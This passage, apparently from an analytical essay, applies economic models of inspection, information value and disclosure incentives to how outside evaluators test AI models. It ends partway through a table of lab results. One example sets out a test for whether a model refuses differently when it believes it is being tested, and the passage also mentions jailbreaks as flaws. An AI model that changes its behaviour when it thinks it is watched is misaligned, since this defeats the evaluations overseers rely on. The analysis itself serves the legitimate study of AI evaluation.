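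The evaluations found the same downward bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed the bias to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet and proposed a correction based partly on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the underestimation was substantial.

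A model that allows for unequal difficulty improves the estimate. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) recommends such a model, together with the *jackknife* estimator. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of defects that exactly one of k inspectors found, multiplies it by (k − 1)/k, and adds the result to the number of distinct defects found. With five evaluators in the 20-flaw example, 3.6 flaws have a single finder on average, so the estimate is 12 + 0.8 × 3.6, or about 15, which is closer to 20 but still too low.

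Briand and colleagues also tried to correct the models using their errors on earlier inspections. They identified theoretical limits to this approach, and their data confirmed those limits. An AI developer might face the same limits if it used last year's model to correct an estimate for this year's.

Estimates from small samples are also unstable. If two evaluators find 6 and 5 flaws, the estimated total is 10 if they share 3 of them and 15 if they share 2. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argued for reporting a range instead of a single number, but a range based on the wrong model can still miss the true total.

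Much of this evidence comes from artificial cases. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, noted that earlier researchers had tested capture-recapture models on documents with a known number of defects. Walia and Carver instead used real requirements documents from a student software project. The true number of flaws in a frontier model is unknown, so nobody can check an estimate against it as they could with planted defects.

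Applying capture-recapture to AI evaluation is risky. The method seems to need at least four inspectors in software reviews, but only two outside groups had early access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is also unclear when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw, and a broader definition increases the overlap between evaluators' findings, which lowers the estimated total number of flaws. Evaluators would have to share complete lists of their findings, including known duplicates. A bounty programme that pays only for the first report of each flaw gives people little reason to report duplicates.

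Even so, an underestimate can be useful. If evaluators have similar skills and the formula still implies that dozens of flaws remain, the true number is probably higher. An estimate that few flaws remain deserves much less trust.

### Results that are worth more or less together

Counting distinct flaws assumes that each finding is useful by itself, but some findings matter only alongside others. Economists describe this in general terms by calling any piece of evidence a *signal* and measuring its value by how much it improves the decision someone makes after seeing it.

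Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals substitutes if each becomes less valuable when the other is available, and complements if each becomes more valuable. They require this to hold for every possible decision. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, apply the idea to one decision at a time. If V is the expected payoff from deciding with the given signals, A and B are *informational substitutes* when

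V(A and B) − V(A) ≤ V(B) − V(no signal)

They are *informational complements* when the inequality goes the other way.

Chen and Waggoner's simplest examples involve guessing a fair coin flip, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess. If signals A and B each reveal the result, seeing either one raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, and then seeing the other adds nothing. Suppose instead that A and B are random bits and the coin landed heads exactly when they differ. Seeing only one bit leaves the chance of heads at 50%, so the expected payoff stays at 0.5, but seeing both reveals the result and raises it to 1.

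Something very similar can happen in model testing. Suppose the question is whether a model behaves differently when it expects a test. One evaluator observes whether the model refuses a dangerous request after being told that it is being tested, and another observes whether it refuses the same request in what looks like ordinary use. If each result is equally likely to be a refusal or an answer, neither result alone gives any information about the question, but comparing the two answers it.

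The same two tests can be complements for one decision and substitutes for another. Suppose a model is dangerous only if its safeguards are easy to bypass *and* it has dangerous knowledge behind them. Each has an independent probability of 50%, and one test would reveal each. Releasing a safe model is worth 10 to the developer, and delaying is worth 0. The value of the tests depends on the harm from releasing a dangerous model:

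- **If the harm is 8:** the developer would release the model without any tests. It would still do so after one bad result, since the expected payoff is 1. Neither test is worth anything alone, but the two together are worth 2 because they tell the developer when to delay.
- **If the harm is 40:** the developer would delay without any tests. One good result is enough to change its mind, so either test alone is worth 5 and the other then adds only 2.5.

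Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that, when a decision has a finite number of options, one source of information can make a second less valuable only if the first could change the decision by itself. If it couldn't, the second source keeps its value or becomes more useful. A test that would never change a release decision by itself can therefore still be worth running if it makes another test more informative.

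Sources that could each change the decision may also be complements, meaning that seeing one makes the other more valuable. In one case that Shah and colleagues worked through, two sources informed different choices, and seeing one multiplied the other's value by 2.25. When both sources informed the same choice, seeing one cut the other's value from 2.5 to 0.09. They suspect this pattern is general but haven't proved it. If it is general, five evaluators who all advise on whether to release a model will duplicate each other more than five who advise on separate safeguards.

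A single report can contain some findings that duplicate another evaluator's and others that are useful only when combined with them. Chen and Waggoner give an example in which each of two signals has one part that repeats the other signal and one part that is useful only in combination with it. The signals as a whole are substitutes if the repeated part matters more to the decision. If a developer redacts the part of a report that another evaluator needed for a comparison, only the duplicate part is left.

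When findings matter only together, cheaper access for one evaluator can make testing worthwhile for both, but it doesn't guarantee that either will test. Suppose evaluators A and B each hold one of the two bits, each values a correct guess at 1, and each pays 0.2 to run its test. B's test adds 0.5 if A also tests and nothing otherwise, and the same is true for A. Both may therefore test, or neither may, and cutting the cost to 0.1 still leaves it possible that neither does. If A's cost were 0.6 instead, A would never test, so B wouldn't either. Lowering A's cost to 0.4 would then make it possible for both to test, even with B's cost unchanged.

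Complements are also harder for a funder to choose. Chen and Waggoner show that if tests are substitutes, efficient algorithms can pick a set within a budget that is worth at least 63% of the best possible set, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best value when tests are complements. A funder who considers tests one at a time will reject both tests in a valuable pair, so it would do better to ask evaluators to propose combinations.

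A group of evaluators can also be valuable when nobody combines their results. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) studies a decision maker who learns the question, then picks a single source to use. To adapt Wang's example, suppose a model's one serious weakness is equally likely to be in biology, cybersecurity or persuasion. One specialist can tell whether it is in biology, and another can tell whether it is in persuasion. A generalist uses one of their two methods at random and reports which one it used.

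If the question is whether the weakness is in persuasion, the persuasion specialist is always right, the generalist is right 83% of the time, and the biology specialist is right 67% of the time. If the question is about biology, the ranking of the specialists reverses. Neither specialist is always better than the generalist, but a government that can choose the specialist suited to the question never does worse than it would with the generalist.

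Wang proves that if a set of sources does at least as well as a single rival source on every question, then picking one source from the set at random, with some fixed probabilities, and disclosing which was picked is at least as informative as using the rival. This supports keeping several specialists available, but it doesn't apply to a comparison that needs two of their results at once.

### How evaluators can get stuck with a slower test

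Complementary tests often have to happen in a particular order. An evaluator might need to check how accurate an automated grader is before using it to score thousands of a model's answers. The check alone produces no findings about the model, so an evaluator who needs a result this week may skip it.

Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, show how a whole community can get stuck this way. Researchers arrive one after another, each makes one observation, and everyone sees all the results. Each wants to reduce the uncertainty about an unknown quantity ω as much as possible right away. In their example, there are three possible observations:

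X₁ = 3ω + b + noise

X₂ = b + noise

X₃ = ω + noise

The noise is independent each time and has a variance of 1, while b is a fixed but unknown bias. In AI evaluation, ω might be how often a model misbehaves. X₃ would be a simple direct test, X₁ a more sensitive test that relies on an automated grader, and X₂ a check of the grader's bias.

Let σ² be the variance of researchers' beliefs about b. Used alone, X₁ estimates ω with an error variance of (σ² + 1)/9, compared with 1 for X₃, so the first researcher prefers X₃ whenever σ² is above 8. X₂ is no use to that researcher because it contains no information about ω by itself. Since X₃ contains no information about b, every later researcher faces the same choice, and nobody checks the grader.

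This is a *learning trap*. Subtracting X₂ from X₁ removes the bias and leaves 3ω plus noise with a variance of 2, so one observation of each provides 2.25 times as much information about ω as two observations of X₃. The researchers will still learn ω eventually, but much more slowly than they could.

The trap arises because the benefits of checking the grader go to later researchers, not because anyone in this model hides results or misunderstands anyone else's. It also depends on the direct test, X₃, being available. Without X₃, researchers could learn ω only by using both X₁ and X₂, so they would have to learn about the bias in the process.

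Liang and Mu prove a general version of this. If revealing the quantity of interest takes at least as many sources as there are unknowns, counting that quantity and all the biases, researchers end up learning efficiently. If fewer sources are enough, researchers can get stuck learning inefficiently, depending on their initial beliefs. The example has two unknowns, but X₃ alone is enough to reveal the quantity of interest.

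There is no limit to how much a trap can slow learning, although the average loss per period disappears in the very long run if ω stays fixed. If the unknowns keep changing, the average loss can be large too. This seems closer to the situation of AI evaluators, since developers keep replacing their models.

*Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018), an earlier version of the work, compares several remedies. In this example, giving each researcher more observations of a single source makes the trap more likely, because with B observations each, the first researcher prefers the sensitive test only if σ² is below 8/B. If each researcher can instead divide two observations between sources, the best choice is to observe X₁ and X₂ once each, and the trap disappears. In general, letting researchers divide a large enough batch always works, but the size needed depends on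 the details.

Another remedy is for a funder to publish precise information about the biases. Once researchers understand the grader well enough, the sensitive test becomes the best choice for each of them. Liang and Mu found that traps persist even if researchers care a little about those who come later.

If this carries over to AI evaluation, the kind of support evaluators get matters. Free model credits let an evaluator run more of the test it already prefers. A longer engagement or funding for shared tools would help it check a new method and then benefit from using it. But real evaluators are probably less prone to traps than the researchers in the model, because organisations like METR test one AI model after another and can reuse a tool they have checked.

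Shah and colleagues suggest that their result about changing decisions explains these traps. That seems doubtful as a general explanation, because they concede that their argument has no direct analogue for continuous choices, and researchers in Liang and Mu's main model estimate a number that can take any value.

### When repeating a test is worthwhile

Each finding counts once toward coverage, so a second evaluator who confirms it adds nothing to the total, even if the finding was uncertain. Replicating a jailbreak is mostly a waste of effort, because anyone can easily verify it by trying it. But a claim that a model deceives its users may depend on how somebody interpreted a few transcripts, so replicating it may prevent a serious mistake.

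For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain flaw. A test detects the flaw 80% of the time if it is there and gives a false alarm 20% of the time if it isn't. The developer loses 6 if it makes the repair and 10 if it leaves a real flaw in place, so it should repair only if the probability of a flaw is above 60%. After one positive result, the probability is 50%, so the developer does nothing and its expected loss is 5.

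An independent replication would be positive half the time. A positive result raises the probability to 80%, and the developer repairs the flaw at a cost of 6. A negative result lowers the probability to 20%, and the expected loss is 2. The average loss is now 4, down from 5, so the replication is worth 1. If the original finding had been certain, the replication would have been worth nothing, because the developer would have repaired the flaw anyway.

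A replication must be able to fail when the original finding was wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive would raise it to about 9% if the tests were independent, but to less than that if they tend to produce false positives for the same people.

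If two groups of AI evaluators share a grader that mistakes harmless answers for dangerous ones, the second group will probably repeat the first group's mistake. A good replication tests the same claim with a different method, because re-running the original test exactly won't reveal a fault in its design.

Clean results need the same caution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular hard flaw like those in the 20-flaw example. If five independent evaluators all fail to find it, the probability falls only to 44%, because all five would miss the flaw 77% of the time even if it were there. If all five ran the same test and got the same clean result, the probability would fall only to 49%. For an easy flaw, five independent clean results would lower the probability from 50% to 3%.

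## How disclosure changes the incentive to look

The evaluators in the earlier examples shared whatever they found. Real evaluators can choose what to publish, and what they expect to publish or read from others affects how much they test.

### When published results replace private research

Developers and government institutes publish some of their test results. Anyone can read these for free, so other evaluators may do less research of their own. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) examines whether people end up knowing more or less as a result.

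In Ui's model, a policymaker such as a central bank publishes an estimate of an unknown quantity θ. Many people read it and can then pay to learn more, at a cost proportional to how much uncertainty they remove. Each person wants to choose an action close to αA + βθ, where A is the average of everyone's actions. Actions are strategic complements if α is positive, which means people want to match each other, and strategic substitutes if α is negative, which means they want to differ. These terms describe the actions people take with their information, not their research efforts.

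If α is zero, nobody cares what the others do. One more unit of public information replaces exactly one unit of private research, and people know as much as before. If α is positive, public information also helps people predict what everyone else will do, so they give up more than one unit of private research for each new public unit and end up knowing less. If α is negative, public information is less useful than private information because everyone else has it too, so people give up less than one unit and end up knowing more.

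For example, suppose each evaluator wants its estimate of a model's risk to be halfway between the truth and the average estimate, perhaps because it fears being the only one to raise the alarm. Then α and β are both 0.5. With a research cost of 0.5 per unit of information, Ui's model gives these results:

| Uncertainty (variance) after publication | Share that private research removes | Uncertainty that remains |
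|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 |
| 1.125 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

Better publication leaves everyone less well informed here. When the others do less research, their estimates follow the truth less closely, so each evaluator has less reason to learn the truth. Evaluators would know more than in the first row only if the published results alone reduced the variance below 0.36.

An evaluator that wants a distinctive result is closer to the case where α is negative. With α = −0.5, β = 1.5 and a research cost of 4.5, if better publication reduces the variance it leaves from 3.1 to 1.5, the final variance falls from 1.56 to 1.21.

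Less private research isn't necessarily bad, since it saves money. Ui finds that once these savings are counted, publishing something is always better than publishing nothing. But in a related model with less flexible research, publishing nothing can be best.

### Why a biased evaluator looks for evidence

Ui's agents use information to make their own decisions, but some evaluators want to influence someone else's. A firm that hopes for more work from a developer may want a government to believe the developer's model is safe, while a campaign group may want the government to believe it is unsafe.

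*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) studies a sender who wants a reader to believe a claim as strongly as possible, whether or not it is true. The sender can pay to look for evidence but may find none. They can't forge evidence, but they can hide what they find by claiming to have found nothing.

Suppose the reader initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5, and the evidence is 80% accurate. Favourable evidence raises the probability to 0.8, and unfavourable evidence lowers it to 0.2. The two are equally likely, so a sender who must reveal everything can expect the reader's probability to average 0.5, the same as without investigating. The sender therefore has no reason to pay for an investigation.

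This follows because a rational reader's belief after seeing the evidence will, on average, equal the reader's belief now. A sender can't expect to change that average unless it can choose what the reader sees.

If the sender can hide unfavourable evidence, the reader becomes suspicious of silence. Let x be the probability that the sender has evidence, γ the accuracy of that evidence, and t the probability that the sender hides unfavourable evidence. After silence, the reader gives the claim a probability of

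P = (1 − x + x(1 − γ)t) / (2(1 − x) + xt)

If the reader's initial belief in the claim is 0.5, the belief after silence is the chance of silence if the claim is true, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of silence if the claim is false. When the evidence is 80% accurate and the sender hides all bad news, silence lowers the belief to 0.4 if the sender has evidence half the time. If the sender has evidence 90% of the time, silence lowers it to about 0.25, which is nearly as bad for the sender as revealing the bad news.

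This suspicion gives the sender a reason to investigate. If the reader expects the sender to have evidence half the time, finding nothing leaves the reader's belief at 0.4. If the sender finds evidence, the belief rises to 0.8 when the news is good and stays at 0.4 when the sender hides bad news, for an average of 0.6. Evidence is therefore worth 0.2 to the sender, minus any cost of hiding it. But the reader's belief still averages 0.5 overall, so the sender would save money if it could prove that it had never looked.

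### How penalties for hiding can reduce investigation

Punishing senders for hiding evidence works if their chance of having evidence is fixed. If that chance is 90% and the reader expects the sender always to hide bad news, the sender gains only about 0.055 by hiding it. With a penalty of 0.1 for hiding, the sender will hide bad news only 44% of the time.

But a penalty for hiding bad news also makes investigation less attractive. Xu and Suen prove that a higher cost of hiding always reduces investigation in their model. If the cost of investigation is quadratic, a higher cost of hiding also makes the sender hide a larger share of its bad news and leaves the reader worse off.

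For example, suppose evidence is 80% accurate and it costs the sender 0.125x² to have evidence with probability x. The reader's loss is the average squared difference between its belief and the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false):

| Cost of hiding | Chance of having evidence | Share of bad news hidden | Reader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0.160 |
| 0.06 | 96% | 33% | 0.166 |
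| 0.08 | 88% | 75% | 0.179 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 100% | 0.190 |
| 0.20 | 31% | 100% | 0.233 |
| 0.30 or more | 0% | – | 0.250 |

As the penalty rises, the sender investigates less, so the reader has more reason to think that a silent sender found nothing. Silence therefore damages the sender's case less, which makes hiding bad news more attractive. In this example, that effect outweighs the higher penalty. With a different cost function, a higher penalty could reduce hiding, but it would still reduce investigation.

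Xu and Suen point to a similar result by Dahm, Gonzales and Porteiro (2009), who showed that forcing pharmaceutical companies to disclose their drug trial results can deter them from running trials. The same might happen if a government required a biased evaluator to publish everything it found but left it free to decide how much to test.

Xu and Suen assume that the reader can't pay the sender based on what the sender does. A government that hires an evaluator to run a specified set of tests can partly avoid the problem, because the evaluator earns its fee by running them. Payment won't help much with work that is hard to specify, such as thinking of an attack that nobody has tried.

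### Why a second advocate leads the first to look less

Xu and Suen find that each of two equally capable, biased senders investigates less than it would alone, even if the two want opposite things. A reader may hope to get more evidence by consulting both, especially if they are opponents, because each side then has a reason to look for evidence that helps its case, as in court.

To see why, take the earlier sender with a 50% chance of having evidence, and suppose that hiding is free. Add another source that reveals the truth half the time and otherwise provides no information. The sender's prospects change in two ways:

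- **If it found nothing:** the reader, suspecting hidden bad news, believes the claim with probability 0.4. The sender knows that it is hiding nothing and thinks the right number is 0.5. It therefore expects the new source to raise the reader's belief to 0.45 on average.
- **If it is hiding bad news:** the reader's belief is also 0.4, but the sender thinks the right number is 0.2. It expects the new source to lower the reader's belief to 0.3 on average.

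Favourable evidence still leads to an average belief of 0.8. Finding evidence is now worth 0.55 on average, and finding nothing is worth 0.45. The gain from finding evidence has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, so the sender has less reason to investigate. If the new source always revealed the truth, the gain would disappear.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) proved that experts' decisions to acquire information are strategic substitutes, meaning that each expert has less incentive to acquire information when the other acquires more. This holds even if the experts are opponents. Each expects the other to correct some of the reader's unwarranted suspicion, so each loses less by staying uninformed.

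Experts on the same side also duplicate each other. In *Dynamic Expert Incentives*, Wong and Yang (2018) attribute the substitution between such experts in the 2017 model to cases where both report good news. If the evidence is 80% accurate, one favourable report raises the reader's belief from 0.5 to 0.8, but a second raises it only to 0.94. Consistent with this, Xu and Suen find that two senders on the same side investigate even less than two opponents.

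Two reports can be better than one even if each sender does less work. In Xu and Suen's examples, which use 90% accurate evidence and a quadratic cost of investigation, the reader prefers two senders when that cost is very low or very high, but prefers one when it is intermediate. If the evidence is accurate enough, one sender is also better when the cost is low enough. A single sender then always investigates and reveals everything, so another report could add very little, while two senders would each investigate less and sometimes hide bad news.

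### How costs affect what evaluators disclose

An evaluator must decide both how much to investigate and whether to report what it finds. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) isolate the reporting decision by holding fixed each sender's chance of having evidence. Each sender either has independent evidence or has none, and a sender with evidence can reveal it or stay silent.

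The result depends on the *net* cost of disclosure. Reporting a flaw and withholding it can both be costly, so Kartik and colleagues subtract one cost from the other. They call the difference a disclosure cost if reporting costs more, and a concealment cost if withholding does.

Suppose that the sender wants the reader's belief to be high, and that disclosing evidence lowers its payoff by 0.1. It reveals only strongly favourable evidence. At the borderline, it is indifferent between disclosure and silence. For example, if its evidence justifies a belief of 0.6 and silence leads to 0.5, disclosure gives it 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the same as silence.

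If another source reveals the truth half the time, the sender expects it to raise the reader's belief after silence from 0.5 to 0.55, because the sender thinks the correct belief is 0.6. Disclosure is still worth 0.5, because the sender expects the other source to leave a belief of 0.6 unchanged on average, so the sender now prefers silence. The two senders' disclosures are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that when one reveals more, the other reveals less.

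A concealment cost has the opposite effect. If the cost is 0.1 and silence leads the reader to a belief of 0.5, silence is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the sender. A sender whose evidence justifies a belief of 0.4 is therefore indifferent between silence and disclosure. If that sender expects the new source to lower the reader's belief after silence to 0.45, silence is worth only 0.35, so the sender discloses. Disclosures are then strategic complements, meaning that more disclosure by others leads a sender to disclose more.

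When disclosure has no net cost, a sender that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent holds the same belief as a reader who sees no disclosure. That sender therefore expects that another source would not change the reader's belief on average, so it follows the same disclosure rule as it would if it were the only source.

The result also holds for opponents, who have no common goal to contribute to, so this isn't ordinary free riding. It holds even if the reader doesn't know which way a sender is biased, which could easily be true of an auditor with several clients. The argument relies on a theorem about how people expect new information to change other people's beliefs. Agranov and Detkova have since tested that theorem in an experiment.

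### When cheaper disclosure leaves the reader worse off

In the 2026 model, adding a sender always helps the reader under a concealment cost, because the new sender provides its own information and leads the others to reveal more. Under a disclosure cost, the new sender leads the others to reveal less, which can leave the reader worse off despite the added information.

In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, each sender has an 80% chance of having evidence. That evidence is conclusive 30% of the time. Otherwise it is suggestive and moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. Disclosing evidence lowers the sender's payoff by 0.36. A lone sender reveals all its favourable evidence, because disclosing even suggestive evidence gives it a payoff of 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, while staying silent gives it 0.307.

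If an opponent joins, a sender with suggestive evidence gets a payoff of at least 0.341 by staying silent. Each sender then reveals only conclusive evidence, and the reader's average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. Similar examples exist for two senders on the same side.

Raising the cost of disclosure can help in this case. If the cost rises to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one sender never reveals anything. The other then reveals all its favourable evidence, and the reader's error returns to 0.1864. Cutting the cost from 0.38 to 0.36 can therefore leave the reader worse off. The difference is only about 2%, so the example shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show that it is large.

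The harm comes from making disclosure easier for every sender. If disclosure becomes easier for only one sender, that sender reveals more and the others reveal less. A safe harbour that protects everyone who reports an AI flaw makes disclosure easier for all of them, while a developer's promise to one trusted evaluator makes it easier only for that evaluator. In either case, the effect on the reader is uncertain.

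Under a disclosure cost, a sender that reports first will also reveal less if it expects a better-informed sender to report later. An evaluator with a week of early access might therefore leave out a suggestive result if it expects another group to study the same question for months.

One important assumption is that the senders' evidence is independent. Suppose instead that any sender with evidence has the same evidence, and that disclosure and concealment are both free. Two senders on the same side then reveal more than either would alone, because silence from both looks especially suspicious, while two senders on opposite sides reveal less, because the reader can blame silence on either of them. Evaluators who all ran the same public test may be closer to this case.

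The other assumption is that a sender's payoff rises in proportion to the reader's belief. The results can reverse if a very low belief is disastrous for the sender. Other people's reports might push the belief close to zero, especially if the sender has stayed silent and the belief is already low. The sender may therefore reveal more when rivals are better informed, even if disclosure is costly.

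The results on concealment costs in Xu and Suen and in Kartik and colleagues are compatible because they concern different decisions. A penalty for hiding evidence leads a sender to reveal more of what it already knows, but gives it less reason to investigate. Penalties are therefore more useful for evaluators that would test anyway, perhaps because a contract requires it.

### When one evaluator's search motivates another

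In Wong and Yang's model, two experts on the same side can search for as long as they like for conclusive evidence about a claim. They share every discovery with each other. Either can show the reader proof that the claim is true, but both hide proof that it is false. As time passes without proof that the claim is true, the reader doubts it more, and such proof becomes more valuable to the experts.

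Two equally efficient experts free ride on each other. In one numerical example, the claim has an initial probability of 0.5, and search costs each expert 0.2055 per unit of time at full effort. Either expert would search at full effort alone. When there are two, each starts at about 22% of full effort, so their combined effort starts at less than half of what one would make alone. They switch to full effort only after the reader has become more doubtful.

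Experts with different search costs can behave very differently. Suppose the claim has an initial probability of 0.9, and searching costs the efficient expert 0.05 and the other 0.2. The less efficient expert would never search alone, because proof could raise the reader's belief only from 0.9 to 1. But the efficient expert searches from the start, and the longer it goes without revealing proof, the further the reader's belief falls.

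If neither expert has found anything, both still give the claim a probability of 0.9. Once the reader's belief has fallen to 0.5, for example, proof would raise it by 0.5, compared with 0.1 from 0.9. The less efficient expert eventually starts searching to correct the reader's doubt, which it sees as unjustified. This can happen even if the experts hide bad news from each other, although the less efficient one may then stop searching after a while.

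Lowering the less efficient expert's search cost can also end all search. Suppose the efficient expert's cost is about 0.149, the highest at which it might search alone, and the other's is 0.5. In one equilibrium, the efficient expert searches from the start. If the other's cost falls to 0.3, that equilibrium disappears and neither expert ever searches, assuming the more efficient one always searches at least as much as the other. The efficient expert was only just willing to search, and the prospect of help later makes searching now slightly less worthwhile.

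Something like the motivating effect might occur if a well-funded evaluator is known to be testing a model but has published nothing. Supporters of the model who expected good results might then run their own tests to reassure the public. The effect also requires people to interpret the silence as bad news, but silence is much weaker evidence of bad results if a confidentiality agreement could explain it.

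### Public and private tests

Evaluators can publish their tests as well as their findings. A public test lets others check the work and saves them from building their own. But a developer can train its next model to do well on the test.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society but has tests for only some of them. The developer wants the highest possible score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed set that leaves out some of the tasks cannot guarantee the best result for society.

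In their analysis, a higher score reflects a real improvement on the task, not memorised answers. The problem is that the developer could have improved something more important instead.

Their remedy is to keep the tests private and draw one at random after the developer has chosen its model. Suppose an evaluator can test a model's safeguards in biology and cybersecurity but not in persuasion. If it publishes this, the developer will work only on biology and cybersecurity. If it keeps its tests secret, a developer that considers all three subjects equally likely to be tested will work on all three, so secrecy gives it an incentive to improve even the persuasion safeguards, which the evaluator can't test.

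Keeping the tests secret works only if the developer thinks the evaluator might have the missing test. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is small when the developer's expectations about what will be tested closely match the tasks' real importance. A developer that expects only biology questions will prepare only for biology, even if the tests are secret.

Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. One randomly chosen test gives a noisy score, so an evaluator may prefer to average several. Using ten tests instead of one cuts the variance to about a tenth, but also reveals ten times as many tests in each round. The developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask and can prepare for it. The evaluator then has to find new kinds of task, because drawing new questions from the same limited range won't restore the incentive.

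Truong and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the range of skills a developer works on, not the share of flaws that evaluators find. One can rise while the other falls. If everyone uses one public test, the developer will probably fix the flaws it reveals, but evaluators who rely on it will keep missing the same flaws. If every evaluator keeps its tests private, developers must prepare more broadly, but evaluators may waste time building similar tests or miss faults in each other's. Sharing tests among evaluators but not with developers would avoid some of this waste, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

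### Which evaluators these models describe

The persuasion models fit an evaluator that cares what others believe but not whether those beliefs are right. Advocates are the clearest example. The models may also fit a paid auditor if its future work depends on pleasing the developer, but less well if a wrong opinion would destroy its reputation.

Even for advocates, the assumption of proportional payoffs is doubtful when the decision is whether to release a model. Suppose that a developer will release a model only if it thinks the probability that the model is safe is at least 0.7. Evidence is 80% accurate, and evaluators must reveal everything they find:

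- **If the current belief is 0.5:** the developer won't release the model without more evidence. An evaluator that wants a release has a reason to test, since favourable evidence would raise the belief to 0.8. An evaluator that wants a delay has no reason to test.
- **If the current belief is 0.75:** the developer will release the model unless something changes its mind. Unfavourable evidence would lower the belief to 0.43 and stop the release, so only the evaluator that wants a delay has a reason to test.

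A sender who must reveal everything can therefore have reason to investigate, contrary to the result with proportional payoffs. The incentive also depends on which outcome the advocate with access favors. An auditor that hopes for a release has little reason to test a model thoroughly when everyone already expects it to pass.

These disclosure models assume that evidence can be verified, which fits a jailbreak better than a disputed reading of an AI model's behaviour. It is also hard to verify that an evaluator found nothing, which is why senders in the disclosure models can hide bad news so easily. Recording every test before its results are known would make hiding bad news harder, but it could also reduce a biased evaluator's incentive to run tests.

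The models fail most clearly for evaluators who only want the truth known. Such an evaluator might want to minimise the reader's squared error. If the reader starts with a belief of 0.5, one piece of 80% accurate evidence reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. The evaluator gains 0.09 even if it must reveal everything, whereas an advocate whose payoff is proportional to the reader's belief would gain nothing. Requiring full publication therefore doesn't weaken a truth-seeking evaluator's reason to look, unless publication is expensive.

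The burden of disclosure can still distort what truth-seeking evaluators report. Suppose evaluators report a result only if it reduces the reader's expected error by more than 0.05, and the reader draws no conclusion from silence. An evaluator with the only evidence will report it, because it reduces the expected error by 0.09. If someone else has already published a favourable result, the reader's belief is 0.8. The evaluator won't report a second favourable result, which would raise the belief to 0.94 and reduce the expected error by only 0.02. But it will report an unfavourable result, which would return the belief to 0.5 and reduce the expected error by 0.09. Published reports would then leave out confirmations and make evaluators seem to disagree more than they do.

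## Laboratory experiments on acquiring and sharing information

In the models in the earlier sections, people work out how much testing is worth to them, given what everyone else is doing. Economists have checked this assumption in the laboratory. They give volunteers, mostly students, a simple task in which information is costly, and pay them according to their choices. The volunteers do not test AI models, but their behaviour shows whether people cut back when others do the work, and by how much.

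### Free riding when everyone can see the results

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) gave 100 people in Sydney a choice between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option earned 10 points a second. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it earned 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 points a second on average. If it was bad, it earned nothing. People could learn whether it was good only by trying it, which meant giving up the safe points. Each person played six games, which lasted two minutes on average.

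Participants played in groups of two or three and could see each other's choices and payoffs. In some groups, everyone had the same risky option, so each person's results were useful to the whole group. In the other groups, each person's risky option was good or bad independently of the others', so nobody could learn about their own option by watching.

Someone who learns only from their own attempts should keep trying the risky option until the chance that it is good falls to 23%. A pair that cared about its joint payoff would continue until the chance fell to 10%. But in many of the model's equilibria, the members of a pair start taking turns while the chance is still about 34%, with one trying the risky option while the other collects the safe payment and watches.

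Between 34% and 23%, each member of a pair that shared a risky option tried it 51% of the time, close to the 50% that turn-taking implies. People who couldn't learn from each other tried theirs 78% of the time. The difference of 27 percentage points is only about half the predicted one, because people on their own should always have tried the risky option in this range.

Pairs still made more total effort than one person alone, with an average of 1.01 people trying the risky option at any moment, compared with 0.78. If each member of a pair had tried it as often as a person alone, the total would have been 1.55, so free riding eliminated about 70% of the possible gain.

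People also earned more when they could learn from each other. In pairs, average payoffs were 1,236 points when they could and 1,031 when they couldn't, although this difference was only marginally significant. In groups of three, the averages were 1,420 and 981.

Some of the cutting back came too early for the theory to explain. At the start of a game, when everyone should have tried the risky option, members of pairs with a common option did so 68% of the time, compared with 90% for people who couldn't learn from each other. Hoelzemann and Klein speculate that people meant to free ride later but misjudged when to start.

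### When partners share the reward

In the Sydney experiment, one person's success gave the others information but no money. Evaluators who want a safer model also benefit directly when someone else finds a flaw. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) included a shared reward of this kind.

The participants were 384 students in Amsterdam. They worked in pairs, with a new partner in each of 30 rounds, on projects that had a 50% chance of being good. Each person could spend up to €2 in each of two stages, and a success in either stage paid both partners €13. A bad project never succeeded. Some pairs worked on one joint project, while in others each partner had a separate one. Only some people saw how much their partner had spent in the first stage before choosing how much to spend in the second.

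In theory, partners on a joint project should hold back at first if their effort is visible. When a partner sees that hard work has failed, they will conclude that the project is probably bad and do less in the second stage. The students behaved very differently:

| Project | Partner's effort | First stage: predicted | First stage: observed | Second stage: predicted | Second stage: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
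| Joint | Hidden | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
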